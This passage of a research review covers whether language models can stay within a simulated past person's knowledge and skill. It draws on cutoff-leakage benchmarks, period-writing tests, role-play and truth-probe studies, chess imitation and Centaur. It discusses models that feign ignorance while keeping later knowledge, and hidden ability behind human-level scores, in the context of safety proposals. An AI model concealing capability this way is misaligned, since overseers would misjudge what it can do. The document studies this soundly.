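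A model can also answer correctly after openly using knowledge from after the cutoff. One model was asked, with a cutoff at the end of 2020, whether El Salvador used Bitcoin as legal tender. It wrote that the country's legislature had voted for this on 9 June 2021, then said it had no information about events after 2020 and answered "No", which the benchmark counts as a success.

These results also make the 19.2% figure look less reliable. With the same instruction, GPT-4o changed its answer to 14% of causal questions in Gao and colleagues' experiment and 57% in Asai and colleagues'. Asai and colleagues used only questions that every model answered correctly without a cutoff, which should have made the task harder because the models knew all the modern answers. Neither study explains the difference. Models often failed on such questions in both studies, but the results don't establish a dependable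 failure rate.

Asai and colleagues also built a benchmark from 900 wars, battles and other events since the thirteenth century. Each question is whether an event with a given name has ever occurred, and the cutoff is set between zero and nine years before the event. Llama-3.3-70B succeeded 72.0% of the time with the instruction alone and 89.5% when it also restated the cutoff and recalled facts.

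The correct answer under every cutoff in the benchmark is "No", so a model that denied every event would score 100%, and there is no penalty for forgetting too much. Asai and colleagues checked that Llama-3.3-70B knew the year of each event, but only without a cutoff. The reminders may have helped it compare dates, or they may only have made it more likely to say "No". Asking about the same events with cutoffs several years after them would help distinguish these explanations. The gains on the causal questions suggest that the reminders do more than encourage denial, but the correct answers to some of those questions are also denials, such as "never launched".

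### Whether reasoning helps

The findings on reasoning seem to conflict. Gao and colleagues found that two models trained to reason did much better on the causal questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 51%, compared with between 12% and 21% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. Asai and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning often lowered success. Li and colleagues found larger gaps in the three models they classed as reasoning models than in the other six. When the models answered directly, the gaps were 0.086 for the reasoning models and 0.064 for the others.

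Part of the explanation may be that training a model to reason differs from asking an ordinary model to write out its thoughts. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, which had no such training, did worse on the causal questions when they reasoned step by step. They may have recalled the later facts and used them to answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which was trained to reason, started with a higher score, which barely changed.

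Whether reasoning helps probably also depends on the kind of question. The Olympics question has a definite answer for 2018, and a model can reach it by noticing that the pandemic came later and recalling the original schedule. A forecast is harder to correct, because a model that has arrived at 4% can't easily tell whether it would have said 12% without knowing the outcome. Reasoning could therefore correct a wrong year and still leave a forecast biased towards what actually happened.

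Li and colleagues' comparison is weak evidence for their suggestion that reinforcement learning teaches models to justify answers they have already memorised, since the two groups differ in other ways. The reasoning group includes some of the most capable models in the study, which may have memorised more outcomes. The other group includes OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, although OpenAI trained both to reason. A safer conclusion is that training a model to reason doesn't remove leakage from its forecasts. To find out whether it makes leakage worse, researchers would need to compare versions of the same model with and without that training, on both kinds of question.

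### Newer models

In the *ExAnte* benchmark, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) told models to treat a certain date as the present, then asked for the exact date of a later event that nobody could have predicted, such as a shipwreck. They used only events whose dates the model could recall without a cutoff, and counted a correct date as a leak. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on an expanded version of the benchmark. The table shows leak rates when the pretended date was 30 days before the event.

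| Developer | Older model, given only a date | Older model, told to use nothing later | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 34.0% | GPT-4o: 9.5% | GPT-5.4: 7.2% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 34.8% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 5.3% | Claude Opus 4.6: 5.2% |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 96.6% | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 94.4% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 40.5% |

The newer models seem to have improved, especially because Ding and colleagues' version mixes both kinds of wording. But the prompts aren't identical, and the leak rates depend heavily on the interval between the pretended date and the event. When that interval was one day, all three newer models leaked 44% to 50% of the time.

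Ding and colleagues found fewer leaks when the prompt said to use only information from before a date than when it said to assume that today was that date. Putting the cutoff before the question also worked better than putting it after. A prompt that asks for a letter by a doctor in 1890 resembles the wording that leaked more, because it sets a date without telling the model to ignore later information.

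Ding and colleagues then trained two small Qwen models on critiques in which GPT-5.4 judged whether an answer respected its cutoff and explained why. This training cut the smaller model's leak rate on the date questions from 76.8% to 0.8%. A model can get a low rate on these questions by declining to answer, so their other task, which required stating facts about a topic as of a past date, is more informative. On that task, the share of the same model's claims that came from after the date fell from 21.8% to 14.0%, and the accuracy of its claims rose from 61.7% to 66.2%.

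Low leak rates can also come from bad predictions. Liu and colleagues asked models to predict the share prices of seven large technology companies a year ahead, and counted a leak if the prediction missed the real price by less than 3% of the starting price. Telling GPT-4o to ignore anything after the starting date cut its leak rate from 87% to 7%, but the average distance between its predictions and those of human analysts rose from $72 to $491. Gemini 1.5 Pro's leak rate fell from 36% to 6% while its average distance from the analysts rose only from $78 to $85, which is better evidence that the instruction worked. Even so, a prediction that got the direction and rough size of the price change right would not count as a leak if it missed by 3% or more.

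Newer models can also give outdated answers without suppressing anything they know. Vietnam reduced its provinces from 63 to 34 in July 2025, and *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on addresses affected by the change. At least 20 of the models knew about the reform, but 14 of those gave the new province alone in at most 11% of answers when the question had no date. If such a model were told to answer as of 2024, the old province would be correct, but the model would usually have given it without that instruction. A test on recent events therefore has to record the model's answers without a cutoff date in the prompt.

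### Look-ahead bias in forecasting

Implicit leakage matters directly to investors and economists because a model that remembers share prices will look like a good forecaster when tested on past prices, but not when used to predict future ones. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a test for such memories, in which the model is given only a company's name and a date and asked whether the share price rose or fell, with "unknown" as a third option. Because the model has no news to reason from, a confident answer suggests that it remembers the day. However, *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026) points out that failing to recall something in response to one prompt doesn't show that the model lacks the information. Hiding the company's name doesn't reliably prevent leakage either, since other details may identify the episode.

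Another common check for leaked outcomes is whether a model's forecasts get worse after its training data ends. This check can be misleading. Zhang and Stadie applied it to five leading models, using only questions that resolved after each model's cutoff, so none of the outcomes could have leaked. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier of these questions. Models know more about the period just before their cutoff, and this background becomes less useful as time passes. Zhang and Stadie proved that scores alone can't separate the effect of such legitimate knowledge from that of leaked outcomes.

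This objection is weaker against Li and colleagues, who told their models to ignore everything after January 2023, so using more recent background knowledge also counted as leakage. But some of DeepSeek-V3.2's advantage over GPT-5.1 may still have come from three more months of general news rather than from reports of the outcomes themselves.

Zhang and Stadie therefore looked for a sudden change at the cutoff, since background knowledge should fade gradually but memory of outcomes should stop there. They compared four models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, with models from other developers and found no clear jump at any of the four models' cutoffs. They did find a jump of 0.078 in Brier score at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff when they compared it with forecasts that OpenAI's earlier models had made before the outcomes were known. The first comparison could reliably detect only jumps above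 0.05 to 0.11, so it could have missed leakage as large as the average gap in Li and colleagues' study.

Some researchers have stopped relying on instructions to ignore later events. *WorldReasoner* (2026) excludes any question that opened before a model's training data ended, because including them can greatly overstate how well recent models forecast. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) tests models only on economic figures not yet published.

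The gap has narrowed for explicit leakage, at least when the forbidden event is a few weeks or more after the cutoff. There is little sign that it has narrowed for implicit leakage. The 2026 studies that looked for a hidden influence on forecasts still found it in some models, and their negative results can't rule out effects of the size seen earlier. A more informative test would repeat Li and colleagues' comparison of two models with different cutoffs, using many pairs of current models and setting the pretended date just before each question opened.

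## Experiments asking models to write as authors of the past

A forecast can eventually be checked against what happened, but a letter written as a doctor of 1890 has no single correct version. Researchers who ask models to write as people from the past therefore compare the output with what people wrote at the time. This comparison shows how good the imitation is, but it is weaker evidence of whether the model used later knowledge to produce it.

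### Imitating the prose of 1905 to 1914

In 2025, Underwood and colleagues tested GPT-4o's continuations of passages from books published from 1905 to 1914. The continuations often read as modern. One passage, from 1913, ended by introducing the use of cold light in instantaneous photography, and GPT-4o continued it by discussing "wildlife and candid human photography".

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the mismatch between the dates that the dating model gave to authentic passages and the dates it gave to generated ones. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The divergence was 0.310 when GPT-4o was given one authentic passage and 0.350 when it was given 20, compared with 0.006 for GPT-1914, the small model trained only on period text.

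Fine-tuning worked much better by this measure. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model than GPT-4o, had a divergence of only 0.002 after training on about 2,000 passages from the same decade. But the dating model had learned only to estimate dates, probably from coarse features of style, so it could date a passage to that decade because the vocabulary was right, even if the ideas were wrong.

To test the ideas as well, Underwood and colleagues chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. For example, many writers of the time attributed the disease beriberi to a fungal infection rather than a nutritional deficiency. A 1913 description of sunrise on the moon is full of colour, because nobody had yet seen photographs of a world without an atmosphere. The researchers wrote a question for each passage, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on four fifths of the passages at a time, and had it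 answer the questions about the rest.

Three expert readers then judged whether each answer was plausible for a writer in 1914. They accepted 48% of the answers from the ordinary GPT-4o-mini, 64% from GPT-4o and 80% from the fine-tuned model. They found the task difficult and often had to look up what people knew in 1914. Even after discussing how to judge, they agreed only 79% of the time. Anyone checking a simulated doctor's letter for hindsight would face the same difficulty.

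In a second test, other experts saw four unlabelled answers to each question and tried to pick the authentic one. They succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They chose the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time, GPT-4o's 10% and GPT-4o-mini's 4%. Fine-tuning had made the imitation much better, but still distinguishable from the real thing. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (Fittschen, Li and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models trained from scratch on period text respected historical divisions better than fine-tuned modern ones.

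Up to 20% of the answers, depending on the model, contained disclaimers such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", followed by the fact in question. Nobody in 1914 could have written such a sentence, because doing so requires knowing the later fact. The plausibility ratings didn't count these disclaimers as errors, so the ratings are probably too high.

### The Chronologic benchmark

Underwood and colleagues published Chronologic in 2026. Each of its 866 questions comes with a description of a source, its author and its date. One question is about how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, and the model must answer as the nationalist historian Baman Das Basu would have in 1922. Basu wrote that Indians had introduced Western education themselves and had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay's famous memorandum. One of the wrong options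 comes from a colonial government report of 1882, which credits Macaulay. An answer can therefore come from roughly the right period and still be wrong for the author.

The researchers avoided famous books, which models might have memorised. As a check, they removed unguessable names from passages in 16 of their sources and had four models fill the gaps. The models got none right in 240 attempts.

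Chronologic has two scoring methods. In likelihood scoring, researchers measure how probable a model finds the authentic answer and several wrong ones. In free generation, the model writes its own answer, and a Claude model compares it with authentic text. On the harder questions, the comparison also includes flawed answers and uses a scale on which authentic answers average 90 out of 100. Two other models, trained for the purpose, judge the style.

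Sixty-two of the questions ask about things nobody knew at the time. For example, a model has to take the perspective of a 1924 radio textbook and name the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna, which did not exist until the 1940s. The correct reply is "insufficient information", and the prompt recommends this reply for any question the source could not have answered. The same advice appears with questions that do have answers, so a model can't do well by always declining.

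Underwood and colleagues score these abstention questions only as part of a group of 234 questions on knowledge and inference, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1. Even if every point the model lost was on an abstention question, it would still have scored about 85% on those. So it can usually avoid explicit leakage when the prompt invites it to decline.

But a model needs later knowledge to decline. A radio engineer in 1924 would not have recognised the term "ferrite rod antenna". A modern model imitates that ignorance by identifying the device as a later invention, so its answer is determined by a later fact that the answer doesn't mention.

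### Why the two rankings differ

The table shows free-generation scores out of 100 for some of the models. Talkie-1930 here is a version of the period-only model further trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Filling in missing text | Writing a new passage | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5.4, wrong contexts | 83.7 | 54.3 | 85.9 |
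| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |
| Talkie-1930 | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |

The newest OpenAI models, which were trained on the most text about later history, write the most convincing period answers. But Talkie scores highest when researchers measure the probabilities that models assign to answers. Its original version gave the authentic answer the highest probability in 24.9% of the questions that asked for a new passage, compared with 13.6% for a model of the same size trained on web text. On questions about knowledge and inference, the corresponding figures were 44.0% and 34.1%.

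This is partly because the two rankings contain mostly different models. Researchers can't easily get meaningful probabilities from closed models or from models that reason before they answer, so nobody knows how GPT-6 Astra would do on likelihood. It might beat Talkie there too.

However, the order also reverses for two models that took both tests. On passages with missing text, the Talkie in the table gave the authentic answer the highest probability 37% of the time, compared with 11% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. When the models had to write the missing text themselves, Talkie scored 6 and Qwen scored 19. Likelihood scoring supplies the answers, so a model only has to give the authentic wording a higher probability than the alternatives, and Talkie was trained on such wording. To write an answer, a model must also interpret the question correctly, which Talkie often fails to do.

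A reasoning model has another advantage in free generation, because it can consider several drafts and discard the ones that sound too modern. Knowing what came later presumably helps it choose, much as it helps a historical novelist to know when a word entered the language. The scores don't separate the effect of this knowledge from that of general ability. Separating them would require testing a period-only model as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which nobody has done.

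When Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the right questions with the wrong descriptions of the source, its scores fell by 6 to 14 points, most of all on writing new passages. This shows that the model was adapting its answers to the author it had to simulate. But it still scored 54.3 on new passages, more than the 44.0 the older GPT-4.1 scored with the right descriptions, so much of a good score doesn't depend on the simulated author.

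The likelihood results bear more directly on the knowledge bound, because the theoretical argument for a limit requires a model to match the author's probabilities closely over all the texts he might write, and likelihood scoring tests a sample of those probabilities. Talkie comes closest to this match of the models tested, but even its original version preferred a wrong answer in about three fifths of the questions with missing text. Any limit on its knowledge comes from what its developers left out of the training text. Even that limit is hard to guarantee. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) warns that a model of this kind may have absorbed later social values without anyone noticing.

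Free generation tests one answer at a time, which can rarely reveal implicit leakage. In 1861, for instance, an American military engineer discussed whether rifled guns would replace smooth-bore guns in coastal forts, as they eventually did. Gemini 3.6 Flash, writing as the engineer, said that rifled guns were "destined to eventually supersede smooth-bore ordnance". The human editors rejected this answer partly because it "knows too much about the future". GPT-4o was more cautious, but suggested that the two types would coexist "until rifled technology matures further", and scored only 16 out of 100.

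Neither answer mentions an event after 1861. An engineer of the time could have been equally confident about rifled guns, and the question implies that some people were. As with the letters about Koch's remedy, only a comparison of many answers with opinion at the time could reveal hindsight, and Chronologic doesn't include one.

### Characters who should not know

Earlier tests show more directly that models use knowledge their characters lack to act as if they lacked it. *TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) contains 10,895 questions for characters at particular points in four series of novels. For example, Harry Potter in his first year should be unable to name his wife. On a sample of questions about the character's future, GPT-4o kept to what the character could know only 46% of the time, despite an instruction not to mention anything after that point in the story. Asking GPT-4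 to think step by step raised its success rate only from 46.5% to 48.5%.

Ahn and colleagues then added a separate step in which the model identified the book and chapter that a question referred to. If the event lay in the character's future, they inserted a note to tell the model so and instruct it not to answer. GPT-4o's success rose to 94.5%. The model could evidently already place the events in order, and it became better at acting ignorant when it used its knowledge of the later books to decide what to conceal. However, its success on events the character had witnessed fell slightly, from 90% to 83%.

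In *Concept Incongruence*, Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) found something similar with 100 real people who died between 1890 and 1993. They asked models playing these people about American presidents. When the president took office after the person's death, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to answer or said it didn't know only 9.6% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B did so 18.7% of the time. Even when it did, Llama often went on to give the answer. Playing Marie Curie, who died in 1934, it said it didn't know the 46th president, then asked her husband, who told her it was Joe Biden.

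The basic prompt told the models only to play the role, so some of these answers may reflect a different idea of what the user wanted. When Bai and colleagues added the year of death and told the models to compare it with the date of each event, Llama declined about 94% of the time. But the stricter prompt also made Llama less accurate on facts it was still supposed to use. It answered every question about presidents correctly without a role and about 92% correctly with the basic prompt, and its accuracy fell another 6.5 percentage points with the stricter one.

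Newer models are better at this, at least with modern inventions, as Han and colleagues found with smartphones. They also found that GPT-5.5 kept the knowledge that its character denied having. In 519 cases, the model said that its character didn't know a person and then gave a correct fact about that person. When it played that person instead, it gave the right answer in 510 of those cases.

### What a model represents as true

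A model might still treat a period author's beliefs as true while playing the part. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for this with truth probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether the model represents a statement as true.

Sturgeon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures, such as Charles Darwin in 1882, and five typical people of past eras. For each one, they prepared 120 false statements that the person would probably have believed. One of the statements for Darwin is that a substance called the luminiferous aether transmits light.

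With a detailed prompt, the model answered every question about its name, birthplace, era and occupation in character. After fine-tuning on 300 answers in the person's voice, it did so 98% of the time. Yet the probes showed little change. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, fine-tuning raised the scores of the person's mistaken beliefs by only 0.05.

The fine-tuned model also gave up these beliefs easily. When Sturgeon and colleagues presented one as the model's own statement and then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," it stood by the belief 14% of the time. A more intensive method, which also trains the model on the character's outlook and self-descriptions, raised this to 62% but changed the probe scores by only 0.12. Deeper training can evidently make a model defend a period belief without making it represent that belief as fully true.

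Playing a role did raise the probe scores of the person's own mistaken beliefs relative to other falsehoods on the same topics. The probes may also partly track how likely a statement is to appear in text, and a model can represent a fact as true without using it in a particular answer. Still, the probes show that later knowledge can remain available even when the model's writing gives no sign of it, so a convincing imitation of Darwin is not evidence that the knowledge is inactive.

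Fine-tuning can also make a model drift into the past, as it did with the one trained on archaic bird names. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for ordinary-looking training data with such effects. In one example, the model answers as if it were still the nineteenth century, which the paper proposes to detect with questions such as what year it is. A model that replies "1890" has adopted the role, but it may still retain everything it learned about later years.

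An, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Time Travel Engine*, added a signal to the internal activity of four models to push them towards older forms of English or Chinese. The style changed greatly. When asked how to live a good life, one model began, "Thou shalt know thyselfe first". But even with the best of four versions of the signal for each model, 19% to 30% of the people and things the models named came from after the target era.

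Style and knowledge were partly connected in this experiment. When An and colleagues removed the archaic style from the signal, text meant for the oldest era mentioned more things from later periods, so the old language had apparently helped to keep them out. Archaic language in a prompt may do the same, although a model can write "thou" and still mention something that didn't exist yet.

### Caricature and other giveaways

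The best models now make few obvious mistakes about dates. Their remaining errors tend to be exaggerations, such as making women in period fiction too pious. Underwood and colleagues also note that asking a model for a "Victorian" view produces stilted references to propriety.

This kind of caricature is a form of implicit leakage. A writer in 1850 couldn't know which of his habits would look quaint in 2026, so he had no reason to emphasise them. A model that emphasises them is drawing on a comparison with later life, made either by the model or by a modern novelist.

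Another giveaway is explaining what the author would have taken for granted. One question in Chronologic is what a theosophical magazine of 1903 would have said about the soul after death. (Theosophy was a religious movement that taught reincarnation.) A model's answer began "According to Theosophical doctrine" and summarised the doctrine correctly, but from the outside, as an encyclopedia would. The magazine had stated its view of the soul as fact.

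Smaller word choices can also carry later ideas. A medical textbook of 1888 stated that "the real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke". A modern model wrote that the "primary driver" of blood flow is the heart's contraction and relaxation. All these words existed in 1888, but "primary driver" was rare before 1960, and it allows for other causes, unlike "the real cause". *TimeCapsule* (2026) claims more broadly that modern models copy nineteenth-century diction while keeping modern scientific, political and ethical assumptions.

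These faults are becoming harder to see, with scores for writing new passages rising from 26 for GPT-4o to about 71 for the latest models. In a check with six human judges, when two models' scores differed by ten points, a reader had only a 55% chance of preferring the higher-scoring model's answer. If the same relationship holds for authentic text, which averages 90, readers would prefer it to GPT-5.6's writing about 59% of the time.

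Fine-tuning can hide the remaining signs of a machine author even more easily. After Underwood and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 340 examples from the period, its score for resembling human writing rose from 12 to 88, but its score for filling in missing text fell from 66 to 39. They advise readers to give the resemblance score little weight because it is so easy to improve.

These experiments also suggest that the first plausible historical chatbots may come from models that review their own writing more, rather than from models that know less. A reasoning model can often explain why a passage sounds like pastiche, so it could learn to correct its drafts. That would be an improvement for historians and students, but a problem for anyone relying on the knowledge bound, because it would remove the visible signs of leakage while making the model depend even more on what it knows about later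 times.

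## Experiments on whether outputs stay within the simulated person's ability

A simulated doctor could use only facts from before 1891 and still reason better than any real doctor of the time. Most of the safety proposals depend more on a limit on skill than on a limit on knowledge, since they aim to keep a model's work within what humans could produce. Chess is convenient for testing such a limit because ratings measure each player's skill, websites publish millions of games, and a good move doesn't depend on later events that a model might know about.

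### Outplaying the players in the training games

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small language models on the text of games from the chess site Lichess. One model was trained only on games by players rated below 1000, another below 1300, and another below 1500. Chess ratings run from about 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the points. The models received the moves and result of each game, but no ratings, rules or picture of the board.

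The researchers then had the models play against weakened versions of Stockfish, a leading chess program, at several temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly the software favours likely options. If the model gives option i a probability of p_i, the software picks it with probability

p_i^(1/T) / Σ p_j^(1/T)

T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all the options. When T is 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. As T approaches 0, the software almost always picks the most likely option.

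At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated below 1000 played at about 1450, and the model trained on players rated below 1300 played at about 1500. A player rated 1450 should score about 93% against one rated 1000. The models exceeded the rating limits of their training data only at low temperatures, and the model trained on players rated below 1500 never clearly exceeded its limit.

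### A vote among three players

Suppose Ada always finds the best move in the opening, Ben in the middlegame and Carla in the endgame. Outside their own specialities, they choose at random from four possible moves. If the three stages are equally common, each player finds the best move half the time:

1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2

A model trained on equal numbers of moves by all three players in every kind of position learns to give the best move a probability of (1 + 1/4 + 1/4)/3, or 1/2, and each of the other three moves 1/6. At a temperature of 1, it finds the best move half the time, as each player does. At 0.5 it does so 75% of the time, and near 0 almost always. Lowering the temperature works like a majority vote in which one player always votes for the best move and the other two vote at random.

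Edwin Zhang and colleagues proved a general version of this. At a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator's expected score is the average of the scores of the players it learned from, so it can't beat the best of them. At a low enough temperature, it beats the best player if and only if always choosing the most likely move would beat that player. Lowering the temperature also lets an imitator outperform a single player who usually finds the best move but sometimes moves at random.

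The vote fails when the players make the same mistakes. If Ada, Ben and Carla all fall for a certain trap 60% of the time and play the best move 40% of the time, the most likely move is the mistake. A model at low temperature will then make it every time and do worse than any of them.

Edwin Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed to beat its ceiling because its training games lacked variety. They measured how varied the players' moves were in common positions, and found less variety in the games below 1500 than in those with lower ceilings. A player rated 1000 may play like a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, while the errors of a player rated 1500 are more consistent. This explanation is plausible, but three models are too few to establish it.

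The same problem would arise with simulated doctors. If most physicians in December 1890 mistakenly believed in Koch's remedy, a low temperature would produce more letters recommending it. A low temperature would help more with random mistakes by individual doctors, such as errors in arithmetic.

The gains in chess came mostly from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than five points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose only from 22.6% to 29.6%. Edwin Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts can't.

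Their proof also assumes that every player is equally likely to supply the move in any position. If Ada had supplied all the opening moves, Ben all the middlegame moves and Carla all the endgame moves, the model would find the best move every time, even at a temperature of 1. The web is somewhat like this, because doctors write much of its medical text and lawyers much of its legal text. So a model that perfectly imitates each author on their own subject could be better across many subjects than any one of them.

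Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this skill selection and distinguish it from skill denoising, the removal of random errors. They also describe a third effect, skill generalization, in which a model combines what different people contributed to do something that none of them did. In their experiments, simulated experts wrote training data about the parts of a network of facts that they knew, and several kinds of diversity in the data helped the model surpass them. Skill generalization matters most to whether a simulated person's ability limits the model, because only this effect could take a model beyond every contributor on a single problem.

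### Asking for a particular rating

A language model asked to simulate a doctor of ordinary ability has also learned from better doctors. Chess models that take a player's rating as input are a close comparison. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a family of models for players in different 100-point rating bands. Each model was meant to be most accurate at predicting the moves of players in its own band.

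A later system, Allie, is a single language model that is given both players' ratings before the moves. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained it on 91 million games by people of all levels. They then had several versions of Allie, along with Maia, play 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. Most versions of Allie were set to play at their opponent's rating, and the researchers used the Maia model with the rating nearest to the opponent's.

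The table shows how strongly each system played against opponents near the bottom and top of the rating scale. The last two columns give the difference between each system's strength and its opponents' ratings across all levels.

| System | Strength against players rated 1100 | Strength against players rated 2500 | Average difference | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 1251 | 2138 | 146 | 336 |
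| Allie, temperature of 1 | 1134 | 2136 | 127 | 351 |
| Allie, likeliest move, always asked for 2500 | 1799 | 2260 | 328 | 677 |
| Allie with a fixed amount of search | 1180 | 2318 | 80 | 166 |
| Allie with more search in difficult positions | 1196 | 2528 | 49 | 95 |

At low target ratings, Allie played slightly above the target. At high ones, it played 364 points below the target when it sampled at a temperature of 1, and it gave away pieces in ways that strong players don't. Strong players look several moves ahead, and a model without search has to guess where that thinking would lead. When it guesses badly, it gives some probability to poor moves, and playing just one of them can lose the game.

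Against players rated 2500, always choosing the most likely move instead of sampling raised Allie's strength by 124 points. Search, in which the model plays out possible continuations and evaluates the resulting positions, raised it by up to 392 points. Allie had learned both to choose moves and to evaluate positions from human games alone, and a modest amount of extra computation removed its weakness against top players, so imitation had not imposed that limit.

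The Maia chess models trained on the weakest and strongest groups of players both played above those players' level. The model trained on players rated 1100 to 1200 played at 1251, and the one trained on players rated 1900 to 2000 played at 2138. The voting theorem would predict this if Maia chose its most likely moves, though errors in the rating estimates could explain some of the difference.

Newer chess models are better at predicting people's moves. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report that their model Maia-3 predicted 57.1% of the moves in a set of human games, compared with 55.9% for Allie with search and 52.0% for Maia-2, an earlier single-model version of Maia. But these figures measure how often a person played the move the model rated most likely, so they are weak evidence of whether the model would make mistakes as often as people do.

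Suppose a weak player finds the sound move in a certain position 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of six blunders, each 10% of the time. A model that always predicts the sound move will be right 40% of the time, which is the highest accuracy possible. But if the model played the moves it predicted, it would never blunder in this position, while the player would blunder 60% of the time.

A rating also leaves out much of why a person makes a mistake at a particular moment. *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) found that a model's accuracy rose by 5.24 percentage points when it also received the last 20 moves, and by another 2.38 when it received the time control and the time left on the clock. *UniMaia* (2026) found that weaker players are less consistent, which generally makes their moves harder to predict. This suggests that the players whose limits a model would have to respect most strictly are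 also the hardest to imitate accurately.

### Equal scores and unequal abilities

A system whose rating matches the simulated person's may still have abilities far above that rating. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) explains how Stockfish lowers its own strength. At its weakest setting, it can still look many moves ahead, but by design it often plays one of the worse moves it has found. This lowers its rating from at least 3200 to about 1320, so an opponent who saw only the results would take it for an average amateur.

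Limiting how far a chess program looks ahead doesn't make it play like a person. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025) compared people with versions of Stockfish that searched only one to five levels deep. At the same estimated rating, the program's games consistently had more tension on the board, although ratings for such shallow searches are uncertain.

The difference between hidden ability and real weakness matters when the same question is asked more than once. Suppose two simulated pupils each score 50% on a test. One can solve only the easy half of the questions. The other can solve them all but randomly gives a wrong answer half the time. If a teacher lets each pupil try every question ten times and accepts any correct answer, the first still scores 50%, while the second scores about 99.9%.

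Similar averages can also hide a mix of strengths and weaknesses that no person has. *CogBattery* (2026) compared language models with people on standard psychological tasks. The models repeated 75% of nine-digit lists correctly, compared with 33% for people, but when they had to repeat three digits backwards, they succeeded only 61% of the time, compared with 96% for people. Averaged across these two results, the models scored 68% and people scored 64%.

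### A model trained on human behaviour

The models in *CogBattery* might do better at staying within human limits if their training included more examples of people's mistakes. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried something similar by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models in almost every experiment where the two were compared.

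Binz and colleagues also ran Centaur through some of the experiments with its own earlier choices in the prompt instead of a person's. In one of these, the horizon task, the participant repeatedly chooses between two options with uncertain rewards. Centaur's average reward was 54.12, compared with 52.78 for people, and the spread of scores was almost the same. In another task, Centaur reproduced the mixture of good and poor strategies that people use.

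In the horizon task, people explore more when they have more choices left to make. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found that Centaur's choices didn't show this pattern, although Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration in the same task. Similar average rewards can't settle the disagreement, since different patterns of choices can earn the same amount.

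Namazova and colleagues also tested Centaur on a task in which one option gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these odds swap after 50 rounds. A learner should notice the change and switch. Centaur switched less reliably than the Llama model it was built from, and in some runs it never switched. Yet it was better than Llama at predicting the next choice in sequences produced by a standard model of learning.

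The two results are compatible. Suppose a person chooses the first option for 50 rounds and the second for the next 50. A rule that predicts the same choice as last time will be right in 98 of the 99 rounds after the first. But if we use the same rule to play the game, it never switches. Similarly, a model can predict a person's next step very accurately and still behave very differently from that person when it has to produce every step, as when it writes a letter.

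On a card-sorting test that wasn't part of its training, Centaur made many more errors than people. It often kept using a rule that had stopped working, or dropped one that still worked.

On other tasks, Centaur far exceeded human ability. Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that the most basic limits of human cognition don't constrain the model. Bowers (2025) reported that when given longer lists of digits, it sometimes repeated 256 digits perfectly, and that it could give accurate answers in a thousandth of a second when told to. Peters (2025) adds in a lecture, *Large-scale models*, that Centaur either repeated a whole list or lost it completely, unlike people, and that Bowers's group also tested it with an instruction to have a perfect memory.

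A likely reason is that the digits stay in the prompt, where a language model can copy them. Training on human data taught Centaur to make human errors on lists of the lengths that psychologists use, but it didn't remove the ability to copy. The instruction to have a perfect memory is a sensible test of a capability bound, even though no psychologist would give it to a participant. A person can't remember more just because someone asks, and users who want better work from a simulated researcher will ask for it.

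### Simulated pupils and novices

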